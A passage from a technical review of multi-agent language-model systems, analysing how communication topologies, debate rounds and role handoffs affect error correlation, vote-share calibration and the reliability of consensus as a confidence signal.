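The counts in the table don't fit well with Huang and colleagues' explanation that the order of the topologies depends on how much each agent reads. Debaters read twice as many answers as agents in a chain, yet their errors correlate less. One likely reason is that debaters read first answers, which the others gave independently, while agents in a chain read answers that earlier agents may already have copied. The hub and the tree differ in a similar way. If communication affects only linked pairs, the hub's small average rise amounts to about 12 points per linked pair, and the tree's to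 about 21. The tree's average rise is modest mainly because most of its pairs have no link.

The regression table probably contains an error in the row for model family. It gives this predictor a partial $R^2$ of 0.00%, meaning that dropping it would lose no explained variance. But the predictor has a coefficient of 10.4 and applies to about a fifth of the pairs, so it should explain roughly 5%, judging by the other rows. The coefficient is more credible than the partial $R^2$, since the ten-agent panels give almost the same coefficient (10.2).

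Question difficulty can also produce a correlation by itself, as in the earlier example. Subtracting the panel's average result on each question would remove this effect, but it would also force the average correlation among 20 agents to about −0.05. The baseline of +0.35 therefore cannot have been corrected this way, and some of it probably reflects difficulty. Difficulty is less likely to distort the topology coefficients, because every topology was tested on the same questions.

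### Right answers lost and gained

A higher correlation could mean that agents correct one another or mislead one another. To separate these effects, Huang and colleagues compared each agent's answer after communication with its answer to the same question in the independent panel. In the table, the first number is the percentage of right answers that became wrong, and the second is the percentage of wrong answers that became right.

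| Benchmark | Debate | Chain | Tree | Hub and spokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 5.4 / 39.6 | 7.1 / 35.1 | 5.6 / 31.5 | 6.3 / 15.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 25.6 / 11.1 | 31.7 / 9.5 | 30.5 / 7.5 | 23.1 / 6.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.2 / 20.2 | 21.5 / 21.8 | 22.0 / 17.0 | 17.1 / 12.7 |
| GSM8K | 5.9 / 54.7 | 6.1 / 54.5 | 6.6 / 43.7 | 6.0 / 24.9 |
| BBH | 15.0 / 28.7 | 15.7 / 28.9 | 17.2 / 24.3 | 13.3 / 19.8 |

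On TruthfulQA, nearly a third of the right answers in the chain became wrong, but much of this may be chance. In the hub, nineteen of the twenty agents read nothing, so most of their changes must come from sampling a new answer. This alone turned about 23% of right answers wrong on TruthfulQA. The chain's rate was about 9 points higher, and the debate's was less than 3 points higher. On GSM8K, the debate changed no more answers from right to wrong than the hub did, but it corrected more than twice as many wrong ones.

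The percentage of answers corrected is a share of the wrong answers, while the percentage made wrong is a share of the right ones, so a lower correction rate can still produce a net gain when most answers are wrong. Together with the reported change in accuracy, these percentages imply that about 21.5% of independent answers on TruthfulQA were right. Out of 1,000 answers, the chain makes 68 of the 215 right ones wrong and corrects 74 of the 785 wrong ones. That is a net gain of 6 right answers, with 142 answers changed. On GSM8K, where about 80.6% of independent answers were right, the debate makes 47 right answers wrong and corrects 106 wrong ones per 1,000.

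Accuracy can therefore stay the same while the vote share becomes a worse estimate of it. Suppose twenty agents answer two questions. Working independently, 12 are right on the first, while on the second 8 are right and 12 agree on the same wrong answer. The majority answer is right on one of the two questions, and the vote share is 0.6 on both. After communication, six agents switch to the majority answer on each question, so 18 now agree and the vote share rises to 0.9. Half of the individual answers and half of the majority answers are still right, but the gap between confidence and accuracy has grown from 0.1 to 0.4.

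### Two opposite errors of vote share

Huang and colleagues identify two ways in which the vote share goes wrong. Let $v$ be the share of the winning answer and let $C=1$ if that answer is right. Among questions whose vote share is close to some value $s$,

$$\text{vote share too low: }\Pr(C=1\mid v\approx s)>s$$

$$\text{vote share too high: }\Pr(C=1\mid v\approx s)<s$$

They call the first "diversity-induced under-confidence" and say it requires the strongest rival answer to have far fewer votes than the winner. This happens when wrong answers scatter, as in arithmetic, where so many mistakes are possible that two agents who make one seldom reach the same number. Suppose each agent is right 45% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among eleven wrong answers, each with probability 5%. The vote share will usually be near 0.45, yet a plurality of twenty independent agents is right about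 99% of the time. The vote share is lower because it measures how often one agent is right, while the panel's accuracy depends on the margin over the next most common answer.

On GSM8K, for example, the independent panel answered 94.7% of the test questions correctly, and its vote shares were generally lower than its accuracy.

They call the opposite error "communication-induced over-confidence", where the agents behind the winning answer depend strongly on one another and their influence has drawn votes to a wrong answer. Their example is the chain topology on TruthfulQA, where the questions invite a particular misconception. The first agents may well state it, and later agents then read several answers supporting it. The panel answered only 20% to 24% of the TruthfulQA test questions correctly, whichever topology it used.

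The definition doesn't test whether communication caused the inflated vote share, even though the label includes the word "communication". Agents that never communicate already have a correlation of about 0.35, so a panel of them can also meet the dependence condition. Attributing the inflation to communication requires a run of the same agents on the same questions without communication, which the experiment has but most deployed systems don't.

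Because of the two errors, vote shares from different topologies also can't be compared directly. Running all five topologies and keeping the answer with the largest vote share gave 65.0% accuracy, the same as always using the debate. Picking a correct answer whenever at least one topology produced one would have given 73.4%.

### Calibration error by topology

Both errors raise the expected calibration error (ECE). Huang and colleagues computed ECE for the raw vote share and averaged it over the five benchmarks. The values are in percentage points, so 14.6 means an ECE of 0.146.

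| Topology | Panel accuracy | Mean ECE of vote share | Spread of ECE across benchmarks (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 65.0% | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| Tree | 61.8% | 14.8 | 6.1 |
| Hub and spokes | 63.0% | 17.6 | 8.0 |
| Independent panel | 62.4% | 18.0 | 8.6 |
| Chain | 63.8% | 19.5 | 16.3 |

Communication can improve calibration. The debate raises error correlation by 11.8 points, yet its vote shares are on average closer to its accuracy than the independent panel's are to its own. This may be because the independent panel is under-confident, as described above, and some herding raises vote shares that are too low. On GSM8K, the debate raises the proportion of agents that are right from about 81% to 87%, while panel accuracy stays at 94.7%. The votes gather on answers that would have won anyway, which moves the vote share closer to the accuracy.

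The same movement is harmful on TruthfulQA. Huang and colleagues describe the chain's calibration as benign on TriviaQA and "catastrophic" on TruthfulQA, which is consistent with its large spread across benchmarks. For example, values of about 12 on four benchmarks and about 49 on one would produce the chain's mean and standard deviation. The chain may therefore rank last because of a single benchmark.

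The ranking as a whole is weak evidence. The gap between the debate and the independent panel is 3.4 points, and each topology's own values vary by more than that across benchmarks. The tree's result may also be partly due to its smaller panel, since going from 10 to 20 independent agents raised plurality accuracy by 4.1 points in a separate check. The table does support the conclusion that we can't tell how to correct a vote share from either the topology or the amount of error correlation. The direction of the correction depends on whether the task's wrong answers are spread out or clustered.

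### When the hub or the last agent decides

A plurality vote over all agents isolates the effect of communication well because the rule for combining answers never changes, but it represents deployed systems less well. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists three output rules in use: a majority vote, the answer of one designated agent, and that of the last agent to run. A chain or a hub usually uses one of the last two. In the stars that the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) covers, a central agent, such as a judge, uses the others' results to make the final decision.

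Huang and colleagues give the hub one vote in twenty. They write that its answer typically dominates the plurality, but when all votes are equal, one vote can change the result only if the leading answers are tied or one vote apart. Their hub system is therefore almost certain to resemble the independent panel in accuracy, calibration and error correlation. The results don't establish how reliable the hub's own answer is. In the chain, the first agent's uninformed vote counts as much as the last agent's.

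A hub makes the decision in an experiment by Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*. Seven agents judged 448 claims that editors at the fact-checking site Snopes had marked true or false. In the star, six agents send the hub a verdict, a stated confidence and a short reason. The hub $h$ forms its own view, and a formula then combines it with the six:

$$s=\frac{\alpha\,p_h y_h+(1-\alpha)\sum_{j}p_j y_j}{\alpha\,p_h+(1-\alpha)\sum_{j}p_j}$$

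Here $y$ is 1 for "false" and 0 for "true", $p$ is the stated confidence, and the team answers "false" if $s$ is at least 0.5. With equal confidences, the hub has a seventh of the weight at $\alpha=0.5$, a third at $\alpha=0.75$, and all of it at $\alpha=1$, where it decides alone after reading the reports. With GPT-4o, these settings gave accuracies of 0.77, 0.82 and 0.77. When the hub's view did not count ($\alpha=0$), accuracy was 0.69, about the same as one model answering alone (0.70).

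In mixed teams, the hub's model seemed to matter most. A GPT-4o hub with half its spokes running GPT-3.5 scored 0.82, while a GPT-3.5 hub with half its spokes running GPT-4o scored 0.77. Han and colleagues report only that standard errors were below 0.09, so this five-point gap is suggestive at best. Hubs also agreed more with spokes that shared their model. The GPT-3.5 hub's decision matched 81% of verdicts from GPT-3.5 spokes and 69% of those from GPT-4o spokes, although the GPT-4o spokes were more accurate. Han and colleagues interpret this as a preference for familiar reasoning. Shared errors could produce the same pattern even if the spokes didn't influence the hub, since two copies of a model tend to agree anyway. Under either explanation, when a hub and its spokes run the same model, their agreement is poor evidence that the hub is right.

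On longer tasks, by contrast, the strength of the subordinates may matter more than the strength of the hub. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, mixed strong and weak models in teams that search the web under an orchestrator, a hub that also assigns the work. Teams with strong subordinates did better than teams with strong orchestrators in all three model families. The difference from the Snopes result may come from the tasks. On the Snopes claims, all agents judge the same text and the hub weighs their opinions, but in a web search the orchestrator can use only what its subordinates find. A confidence score read from the orchestrator's final text may therefore be a poor measure of the weakest part of the work.

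In the same study, Kim, Gu and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, relative to a single agent. These factors are estimates, based on the tokens in execution traces, of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not counts of wrong answers. Across the six benchmarks, mean success was 46.6% for a single agent, 37.0% for independent teams and 46.3% for centralised teams. Independent teams therefore failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and centralised teams failed about as often as a single agent. After the researchers controlled for the other measures of coordination, the amplification factor had no significant relation to performance on its own.

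Their "independent" team also differs from the usual independent panel because its aggregator joins the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Wrong outputs stay beside the right ones, so the poor results of these teams are not evidence against plurality voting.

### How far a planted error travels

Correlations between answers cannot show where an error started. Several groups instead plant one and follow it. Shen and colleagues forced one of six GPT-3.5 agents to give a wrong answer on 500 MMLU questions that the team had originally answered correctly, and recorded whether the final answer flipped. They then did the reverse, planting the right answer on 500 questions that the team had got wrong. For a graph $G$ and question $Q$, their measure is

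$$\mathrm{TCTE}(G,Q)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i}}\,\mathrm{flip}_i$$

where $\mathrm{flip}_i$ is 1 if the change to agent $i$ flips the result and $d_i$ is the number of that agent's links. Planted errors had the most effect in the fully connected graph and up to 19% less in the sparsest one, a chain. Planted right answers also had the least effect in the chain, and accuracy was highest at intermediate densities. Because the formula discounts well-connected agents, the underlying difference in flips is probably larger than the scores suggest.

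This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, whose chain produced the highest error correlation, mostly because the two groups use "chain" differently. In Huang and colleagues' chain, each agent reads all the agents before it, while in Shen and colleagues' chain, each agent reads only its predecessor. Shen and colleagues allow only graphs without loops, so their fully connected graph is the same as Huang and colleagues' chain, at least within one round. In both studies, errors spread more when each agent reads all the earlier agents.

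Adding links to a network may spread errors only by exposing more agents to them. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, planted a false claim in networks of six grok-4.3 agents with two, four or five neighbours each. Over 36 invented true-or-false style tasks, an average of 0.667, 1.333 and 1.667 neighbours respectively adopted the claim directly, which is a third of the exposed neighbours in each network. On the 12 tasks that they followed to the end, the claim reached 20% of the other agents in the sparsest network and 33% in both denser ones. Each exposed neighbour may have had a one-in-three chance of adopting the claim, or every neighbour may have adopted it on a third of the tasks and none on the rest. Averages from so few tasks cannot separate the two explanations.

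Their theory combines this spread with the benefit of reading more opinions. If each agent has $k$ links, a fraction $q$ of exposed agents adopt an error, and each link carries an expected exposure $\tau$ while an agent keeps repeating it, then one error produces on average

$$R=q\,\tau\,k$$

new ones. Errors tend to die out if $R$ is below 1, which puts an upper limit on $k$. Accuracy puts a lower limit on it. If one opinion is right 65% of the time, a majority needs 17 independent opinions to be right 90% of the time, so each agent needs 16 links. In Niu and colleagues' example of 32 agents with $\tau=0.12$, networks with 16 to 24 links meet both limits when $q=1/3$. When $q=2/3$, errors die out only with 12 links or fewer, and no network meets both.

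The lower limit assumes independent opinions, but language models' opinions are correlated. At a correlation of 0.35, the normal approximation given earlier limits accuracy to about 70% however many opinions are combined, so no number of links would reach the target. The upper limit depends on how an agent's influence is divided among its readers. If they share a fixed total, $R$ doesn't depend on the number of links.

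Repetition can make adoption more likely than a single exposure suggests. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models it by multiplying the chances of escaping each exposure. If each of $m$ neighbours passes on an error with probability $\beta$, then

$$\Pr(\text{adopts})=1-(1-\beta)^m$$

With $\beta=1/3$, an agent has a 33% chance of adopting an error after one exposure and a 70% chance after three. In that study's tests on chain workflows in the software frameworks LangChain and MetaGPT, a planted error spread from one agent to the next. Late agents in Huang and colleagues' chain fail together, possibly because they encounter the same mistake many times.

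Small inaccuracies accumulate differently from false claims. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) treats each agent as adding an independent numerical deviation with variance $\sigma^2$. Averaging $k$ agents at each step cuts that variance to $\sigma^2/k$, so a chain should accumulate $\sqrt{k}$ times the error of a topology that averages. For four agents, this predicts a ratio of 2, which is close to the measured ratio for both a star and a fully connected mesh. Averaging helps because independent deviations can cancel, whereas a misconception shared by all four agents would not.

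These results may differ for stronger models, since Huang and colleagues used small open-weight models and Shen and colleagues used GPT-3.5. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reach near-total consensus with negligible error correction, while small ones keep substantial independence. If that holds generally, vote shares after communication would be even less informative for large models. The grok-4.3 experiment gives some reason to doubt that the pattern is general, since two thirds of the agents exposed to a false claim did not adopt it.

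## What rounds of debate do to the spread of answers

In Huang and colleagues' two-round debate, agents agreed more after reading one another's answers, and their errors became more correlated. Longer debates usually bring the answers closer together, so any score based on votes or entropy indicates higher confidence. Whether that extra confidence is justified depends on why the agents changed their answers.

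### Debate as counting

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, model agents that only count answers. For a question with $K$ possible answers, agent $i$ holds a positive number $\alpha_i^{(k)}$ for each answer $k$, which works like a tally of votes already seen. In round $t$ the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1, and then draws its answer from that set:

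$$\theta_{i,t}\sim\mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha_{i,t}),\qquad y_{i,t}\sim\mathrm{Categorical}(\theta_{i,t})$$

Averaged over the first draw, the probability of stating an answer is its share of the tally. If answer 1 is right, the agent's belief in the right answer is

$$p_{i,t}=\frac{\alpha_{i,t}^{(1)}}{\sum_k \alpha_{i,t}^{(k)}}$$

In each debate round, agent $i$ reads the previous answers of a set of agents $\mathcal N(i)$, which includes itself, and adds one to its tally for an answer each time it reads that answer. By the theorem, if the average belief of the agents in $\mathcal N(i)$ equals agent $i$'s own, its expected belief after the round equals its belief before the round. A process whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale.

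The proof takes one line of algebra. Let $S$ be the agent's total tally, $p$ its belief, and $m$ the number of answers it reads. The expected number of right answers among them is the sum of the beliefs of all $m$ agents, its own included, which the condition makes equal to $mp$. The expected new belief is therefore

$$\frac{Sp+mp}{S+m}=p$$

Identical agents that all read one another meet the condition, because they start with the same tally and add the same answers to it. Choi and colleagues show that the condition can fail when four agents are arranged in a ring. If only one agent answers correctly in the first round, that agent and its two neighbours see the right answer but the fourth agent doesn't, so their beliefs diverge.

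The same algebra shows that, on any fixed graph, each agent's expected new belief is a weighted average of old beliefs, using weights that the graph fixes in advance. If all agents start with the same belief, then before the debate begins, each agent's expected belief for every later round equals that starting belief. On a ring, an agent's belief may drift predictably towards its neighbours' beliefs, but has no tendency to move towards the truth.

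### One round with three agents

Suppose three agents choose between two answers. Each starts with a tally of 2 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, so it gives the right answer a probability of 2/3. Each agent then states an answer, reads all three, and updates its tally.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | New tally | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8/27 | (5, 1) | 5/6 |
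| 2 | 12/27 | (4, 2) | 2/3 |
| 1 | 6/27 | (3, 3) | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/27 | (2, 4) | 1/3 |

The mean of the new beliefs is 18/27, or 2/3 again. But all three agents now share one belief, and chance in the first round decided which one. If they state new answers, the votes will have changed in ways that the unchanged mean does not show.

| | Before debate | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| One agent is right | 66.7% | 66.7% |
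| Two given agents agree | 55.6% | 59.3% |
| All three agree | 33.3% | 38.9% |
| A unanimous answer is right | 88.9% | 85.4% |
| The majority is right | 74.1% | 72.4% |

Unanimity becomes more common and less reliable. The majority vote also becomes slightly less accurate, because a fall in the shared belief to 1/2 or 1/3 lowers its accuracy more than a rise to 5/6 raises it. When the agents lean towards the wrong answer, with a starting belief of 1/3, the majority's accuracy instead rises from 25.9% to 27.6%.

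Agreement in later rounds partly repeats evidence from the first vote. Suppose the first vote is 2–1 and the second is 3–0 for the same answer. The first vote makes the odds 2 to 1 that this answer is right. If three fresh agents had cast the second vote, it would multiply the odds by 8, and the answer would be right with probability 94%. In the debate, the agents' shared belief in the right answer after the first vote is 2/3 if the majority was right and 1/2 if it was wrong. The second vote is then unanimous for the majority's answer with probability 8/27 if that answer is right and 1/8 if it is wrong. The odds therefore rise only by a factor of about 2.4, and the answer is right with probability 83%.

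The main conclusion is partly built into the model. Its agents count their peers' answers and ignore the arguments, so although Choi and colleagues call the update Bayesian, the agents learn how often each answer is given, not which answer is true. The theorem is most useful as a baseline for judging real debates.

### Debate against an immediate vote

To test the theory, Choi and colleagues compared debates among five agents with a plurality vote over the agents' first answers. They used two small models and seven benchmarks of 100 to 300 questions each: arithmetic, GSM8K, two MMLU subjects (medicine and formal logic), two tests of common sense, and choosing the more helpful and harmless text. The decentralised debate has every agent read all the others, the sparse debate arranges the agents in a ring, and the centralised debate has a central agent combine the answers each round. The table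 gives mean accuracy over the seven benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, 2 rounds | Qwen2.5-7B, 5 rounds | Llama-3.1-8B, 2 rounds | Llama-3.1-8B, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised debate | 73.8% | 70.5% | 69.3% | 67.6% |
| Sparse debate | 73.3% | 71.6% | 69.9% | 67.5% |
| Centralised debate | 65.5% | 66.7% | 60.9% | 56.7% |

An immediate vote scored 76.9% with Qwen and 72.4% with Llama, compared with 72.1% and 62.0% for a single agent. Voting also beat every kind of debate on average, and extra rounds usually lowered debate's score.

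The vote's advantage over debate depends heavily on the arithmetic questions. With Qwen, the vote scored 99% on arithmetic and the two-round decentralised debate scored 76%, but over the other six benchmarks the debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. With Llama, the vote stays ahead by about two and a half points even without arithmetic. This pattern fits the earlier finding that a plurality vote does well when wrong answers are scattered.

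Stronger models narrowed the gap between voting and debate but did not reverse it. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the two-round decentralised debate scored 94.0%. With three GPT-4 agents, debate was ahead by less than a point on one of four benchmarks and level or behind on the others. Giving Qwen2.5-7B agents different personas, such as doctor and psychologist, let the debate beat the vote on medical questions by 84.2% to 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272.

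The way a program extracts answers for grading can determine whether debate or voting scores higher. On GSM8K, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% with an extraction method from earlier research. When Choi and colleagues told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Some of the reported advantage of debate may therefore have come from second-round answers that were easier for a program to read.

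The evidence that real debates follow a martingale is weaker than the evidence for voting. Choi and colleagues tracked the mean accuracy of individual agents from round one to round five and described the curves as essentially flat. For Qwen, that description fits four of the seven benchmarks, where accuracy changed by about a point or less. Accuracy fell on the other three, from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic, from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K, and from 54.0% to 49.4% on arithmetic.

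A larger drop in accuracy may have happened before these curves begin. A single Qwen agent answering alone was right on 81.4% of the arithmetic questions and 87.1% of GSM8K. Five independent copies should average the same, yet the round-one averages were 54.0% and 77.4%. Round one was probably measured after the agents had first exchanged answers. If so, reading other agents' answers lowered accuracy on calculation tasks, which neutral counting cannot explain.

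Debate would favour right answers if agents kept every right answer they gave. Choi and colleagues simulated this with the answer key, and the accuracy of five-round decentralised debate rose to 82.9%. Without the key, they tried having agents keep any answer that matched the previous majority, or adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. Both rules improved on ordinary debate, but neither reached the immediate vote's 76.9%.

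### Confidence that favours right answers

The martingale depends on every answer having the same weight. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, let each agent attach a confidence $w$ to its answer, and add $w$ to the tally instead of 1. Belief in the right answer can then rise on average if confidence tends to accompany right answers:

$$\frac{\mathbb E[w\,\mathbf 1\{y=1\}]}{\mathbb E[w]}>p$$

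The left side is the share of all confidence that goes to right answers. Take the three agents from before, and suppose they state 0.9 when right and 0.6 when wrong. Right answers get 75% of the confidence, against a belief of 66.7%, and the expected belief after one round rises to 69.9%. If the agents state 0.9 regardless, the expected belief stays at 66.7%. If they are more confident when wrong, with the two numbers exchanged, it falls to 63.3%. (The inequality is not quite sufficient when confidence also varies widely among right answers, because each update divides by the total weight.)

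Small models don't meet this condition reliably without training. On difficult questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.64 for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues raised these values to 0.75 and 0.76 by using reinforcement learning to reward confidence that matched correctness. They then trained the agents to use one another's confidence in a debate.

They also changed how the debate starts. Instead of using five random answers, the system draws ten and keeps five that include as many distinct answers as possible. The share of questions with at least one right answer among the five rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. The debate that follows is still a martingale. The table shows three of the benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

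| Model and benchmark | Immediate vote | Ordinary debate | Diverse start | Diverse start and trained confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 90.8% | 84.7% | 92.0% | 93.2% |
| Qwen, MMLU | 76.4% | 72.7% | 74.3% | 76.9% |
| Qwen, GPQA | 33.5% | 33.9% | 33.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.0% | 85.0% | 86.3% | 89.0% |
| Llama, MMLU | 71.1% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama, GPQA | 29.0% | 31.6% | 32.1% | 35.2% |

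On the full MMLU, a diverse start alone did worse than voting, and adding trained confidence put it only slightly ahead. Training also taught the agents to answer correctly, so some of the gain may not come from confidence. A control with the same diverse start but no confidence reward helps separate the two effects. The version with confidence beat it in 15 of 16 comparisons, usually by less than two points. In ordinary debates, diversity correlated very weakly with success (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama over 26,624 cases).

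Choosing diverse answers for a debate can lower the majority answer's vote share, so a confidence score should use the original answers. Suppose eight of ten triage answers are "stay", one is "go home" and one is "catheter laboratory". If five are chosen for diversity, they must include both minority answers. The vote share for "stay" then drops from 0.8 to 0.6, although the model's distribution of answers hasn't changed.

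### Right answers that the first vote misses

A debate can also beat voting if agents recognise a good argument for a minority answer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, measure the opportunity as recoverable headroom $\mathcal H$, the share of questions on which at least one agent first gives the right answer but the majority is wrong. The change in accuracy relative to the first vote is then

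$$\mathcal G=\mathcal H R+\Pr(\text{no agent right at first})\,I-\Pr(\text{first vote right})\,L$$

where $R$ is the rate at which the debate recovers the missed answers, $I$ is the rate at which it finds right answers that no agent had at first, and $L$ is the rate at which it spoils a right majority.

Their version of the counting model gives each answer extra weight based on the evidence in its favour. Belief in the right answer rises only if that answer's share of the extra weight exceeds its current share of the tally. This is the same as the condition on confidence, except that it uses the quality of an argument instead of a stated confidence score.

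Zhao and colleagues built teams of four by adding small random changes to one model's weights and choosing versions whose answers complemented one another. They chose the teams using competition mathematics problems and tested them on 300 questions from other subjects. Accuracy and variety moved in opposite directions for teams chosen without an answer key.

| | Before debate | Round 3 | Round 5 |
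|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: majority right | 72.3% | 75.7% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-4B: at least one agent right | 84.0% | 77.7% | 76.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B: majority right | 55.3% | 56.3% | 58.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B: at least one agent right | 70.0% | 59.7% | 59.3% |

With Qwen, the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly was 11.7 points higher than majority accuracy before the debate. By the end of round five, the gap had closed, because accuracy had risen by 4 points and the share of questions with any right answer had fallen by nearly 8. A right answer then remained only where the majority had chosen it, so any remaining dissent was no longer a sign that the team had overlooked the right answer, as it often had been before the debate.

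Some of the gain seems to come from agents weighing arguments. Zhao and colleagues paired correct rationales with wrong ones of equal length, removed all stated answers, and showed them to an agent. The correct rationale moved the agent further towards the right answer than the wrong one did, with both models and on both benchmarks. In another test, three messages supporting the right answer raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%. Conformity alone could produce the second result, so the first is better evidence that the content of the messages matters.

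Their comparison with voting also differed from the earlier one. With 20 answers per question, ordinary four-agent debate averaged 74.8% and voting 71.6% with Qwen3-4B, and 60.1% and 58.2% with OLMo. Most of debate's lead with Qwen3-4B came from one subject with only 60 questions, where debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Without that subject, the lead falls to 0.8 points. In a separate check, Qwen3-4B showed upward drift over the rounds, but the older and smaller Qwen2.5-3B did not. Neutral counting may therefore describe some models well and others badly.

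### Disagreement between agents and instability within them

The spread of a team's answers has two parts. Agents may hold different views, or each agent may give different answers when asked again. Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost*, separate the two for mathematics problems. If $p_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s distribution over final answers in round $t$, and $\bar p_t$ is the average of these distributions, then

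$$H(\bar p_t)=\mathrm{JSD}(p_{1,t},\dots,p_{N,t})+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}H(p_{i,t})$$

The left side is the entropy of the pooled answers. On the right, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the agents' distributions differ, and the last term is the average entropy of the individual agents' distributions. Qiao and colleagues treat agents the way this decomposition usually treats models, so they call the JSD epistemic uncertainty and the average entropy aleatoric uncertainty. These labels are an interpretation, although the equation itself is exact. A mathematics problem has one right answer, so the aleatoric term here mostly measures how unstable each agent's reasoning is rather than ambiguity in the question.

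To estimate disagreement between agents and instability within each agent, one samples several responses from each agent, holding fixed what it has read, and counts the final answers. Suppose two triage agents give five responses each. One answers "stay" four times and "go home" once, and the other does the reverse. The pooled entropy is 0.69, of which 0.19 is disagreement and 0.50 is instability. If a debate leads both agents to answer "stay" four times and "go home" once, disagreement falls to zero and each agent's instability stays the same, so the pooled entropy falls to 0.50.

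Qiao and colleagues ran debates between two agents over five rounds, with five samples per agent at every step. Disagreement generally fell in all the pairings they tried, whether or not the agents converged on the right answer. The other term, instability, stayed low or fell when accuracy improved, and stayed high or rose when debate failed. Pairs of different models started with more disagreement and so could gain more from debate, but in some pairs that included a Llama model, instability cancelled the benefit.

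Five samples per agent are too few to measure small differences in disagreement reliably. Two copies of one model with the same prompt have identical answer distributions before they read each other's answers, so their true disagreement is zero. But if the model is equally likely to give either of two answers, five samples from each copy produce an estimated disagreement of about 0.06 on average. A modest decline in disagreement from the first round of a same-model debate could therefore be sampling noise.

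When the agents are different models, the accuracy figures contradict neutral counting more directly. Qwen2.5-3B debated with the stronger Qwen3-4B for five rounds, without special training, and its GSM8K accuracy rose from 82.8% to 87.3%, while the stronger model's stayed at about 90%. Neutral counting between two agents with equal tallies would have lowered the stronger model's accuracy as much as it raised the weaker one's, so the exchange evidently favoured right answers. But if the weaker agent improves by adopting the stronger agent's solutions, their final agreement is little better as evidence of correctness than the stronger agent's answer alone.

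Token-level scores can move the other way. In a debate between two copies of Qwen2.5-3B, next-token entropy and accuracy both rose over the rounds, so a monitor that treats rising entropy as a warning would have rated the answers less reliable as they improved.

### Why confidence can rise without new evidence

The counting model predicts that agents grow more confident even when they learn nothing about the truth. In the three-agent example, an agent's average belief in the answer it states is 0.56 before the debate, 0.59 after one round and 0.61 after two. The increase is the same when the agents start by leaning towards the wrong answer. If stated confidence follows this belief, its rise cannot help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

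Such a rise in confidence also undermines debates that weight answers by confidence. Once every agent states 9 or 10 out of 10, the weights are nearly equal and the update is close to an unweighted count. A threshold fitted to first-round confidence is also unsafe for later rounds, even if the first-round numbers were well calibrated. Zhu and colleagues report better calibration after training, but they do not break it down by round, so their result does not show whether calibration holds in later rounds.

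Similar caution applies to expressions of agreement in the transcript. Zhu and colleagues found that agents stopped discussing one another's reasoning during training, and added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced". Qiao and colleagues found that agents trained with standard multi-agent reinforcement learning settled into short replies that merely endorsed the other agent's answer. In both cases, the expressed agreement reflects the training method at least as much as any judgement about the answer.

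### When a narrower spread is evidence

By Bayes' rule, convergence on an answer multiplies the odds that the answer is right by

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{the team converges on it}\mid\text{it is right})}{\Pr(\text{the team converges on it}\mid\text{it is wrong})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the narrower spread should not change anyone's confidence. In the three-agent example, the ratio was 2.4 for a 2–1 vote that became unanimous, compared with 8 for fresh agents. Real agents can do better if they know different things and can recognise a sound argument. They can do worse if a wrong answer is tempting, as on the TruthfulQA questions in the previous section, because they converge on it as readily as on a right one.

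The ratio can't be determined from a single debate, but it can be estimated from similar questions with known answers. Among the questions on which the first vote was split, one compares how often the team converged on the first majority when that majority was right and when it was wrong. This requires the first answers, which many systems discard. Suppose the triage tool's five agents first split 3–1–1 and then all agree on "stay". A score computed from the last round alone gives this case the same confidence as one in which all five chose "stay" before reading each other's answers, although the two cases can have quite different error rates.

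## How uncertainty is lost when agents with different roles hand work on

Agents that debate answer the same question, so one can compare their answers directly. Agents with different roles each do part of the work, and one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. An early agent's uncertainty may not reach the agent that writes the final answer, and a score computed from the text of that answer is then unlikely to reflect it.

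### One doubtful finding, three agents

Suppose the triage tool has a researcher, a planner and a writer, and the patient's records disagree about when his chest pain began. The researcher assigns a probability of 0.55 to the pain having begun eight hours ago and 0.45 to two hours ago. The timing matters because one normal blood test is less reassuring soon after the pain begins. But the researcher sends the planner only the sentence "The pain began eight hours ago." The planner decides that a second test is unnecessary, and the writer recommends sending the patient home.

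As in the earlier example of a misread onset time, the writer's sequence log-probability takes the messages it has read as given. If the recommendation has probability 0.97 given the plan, its MSP score is only 0.03. To find the chance that it is right, suppose that discharge is right 97% of the time if the pain began eight hours ago, and never right if it began two hours ago:

$$\Pr(\text{right})=0.55\times0.97+0.45\times0\approx0.53$$

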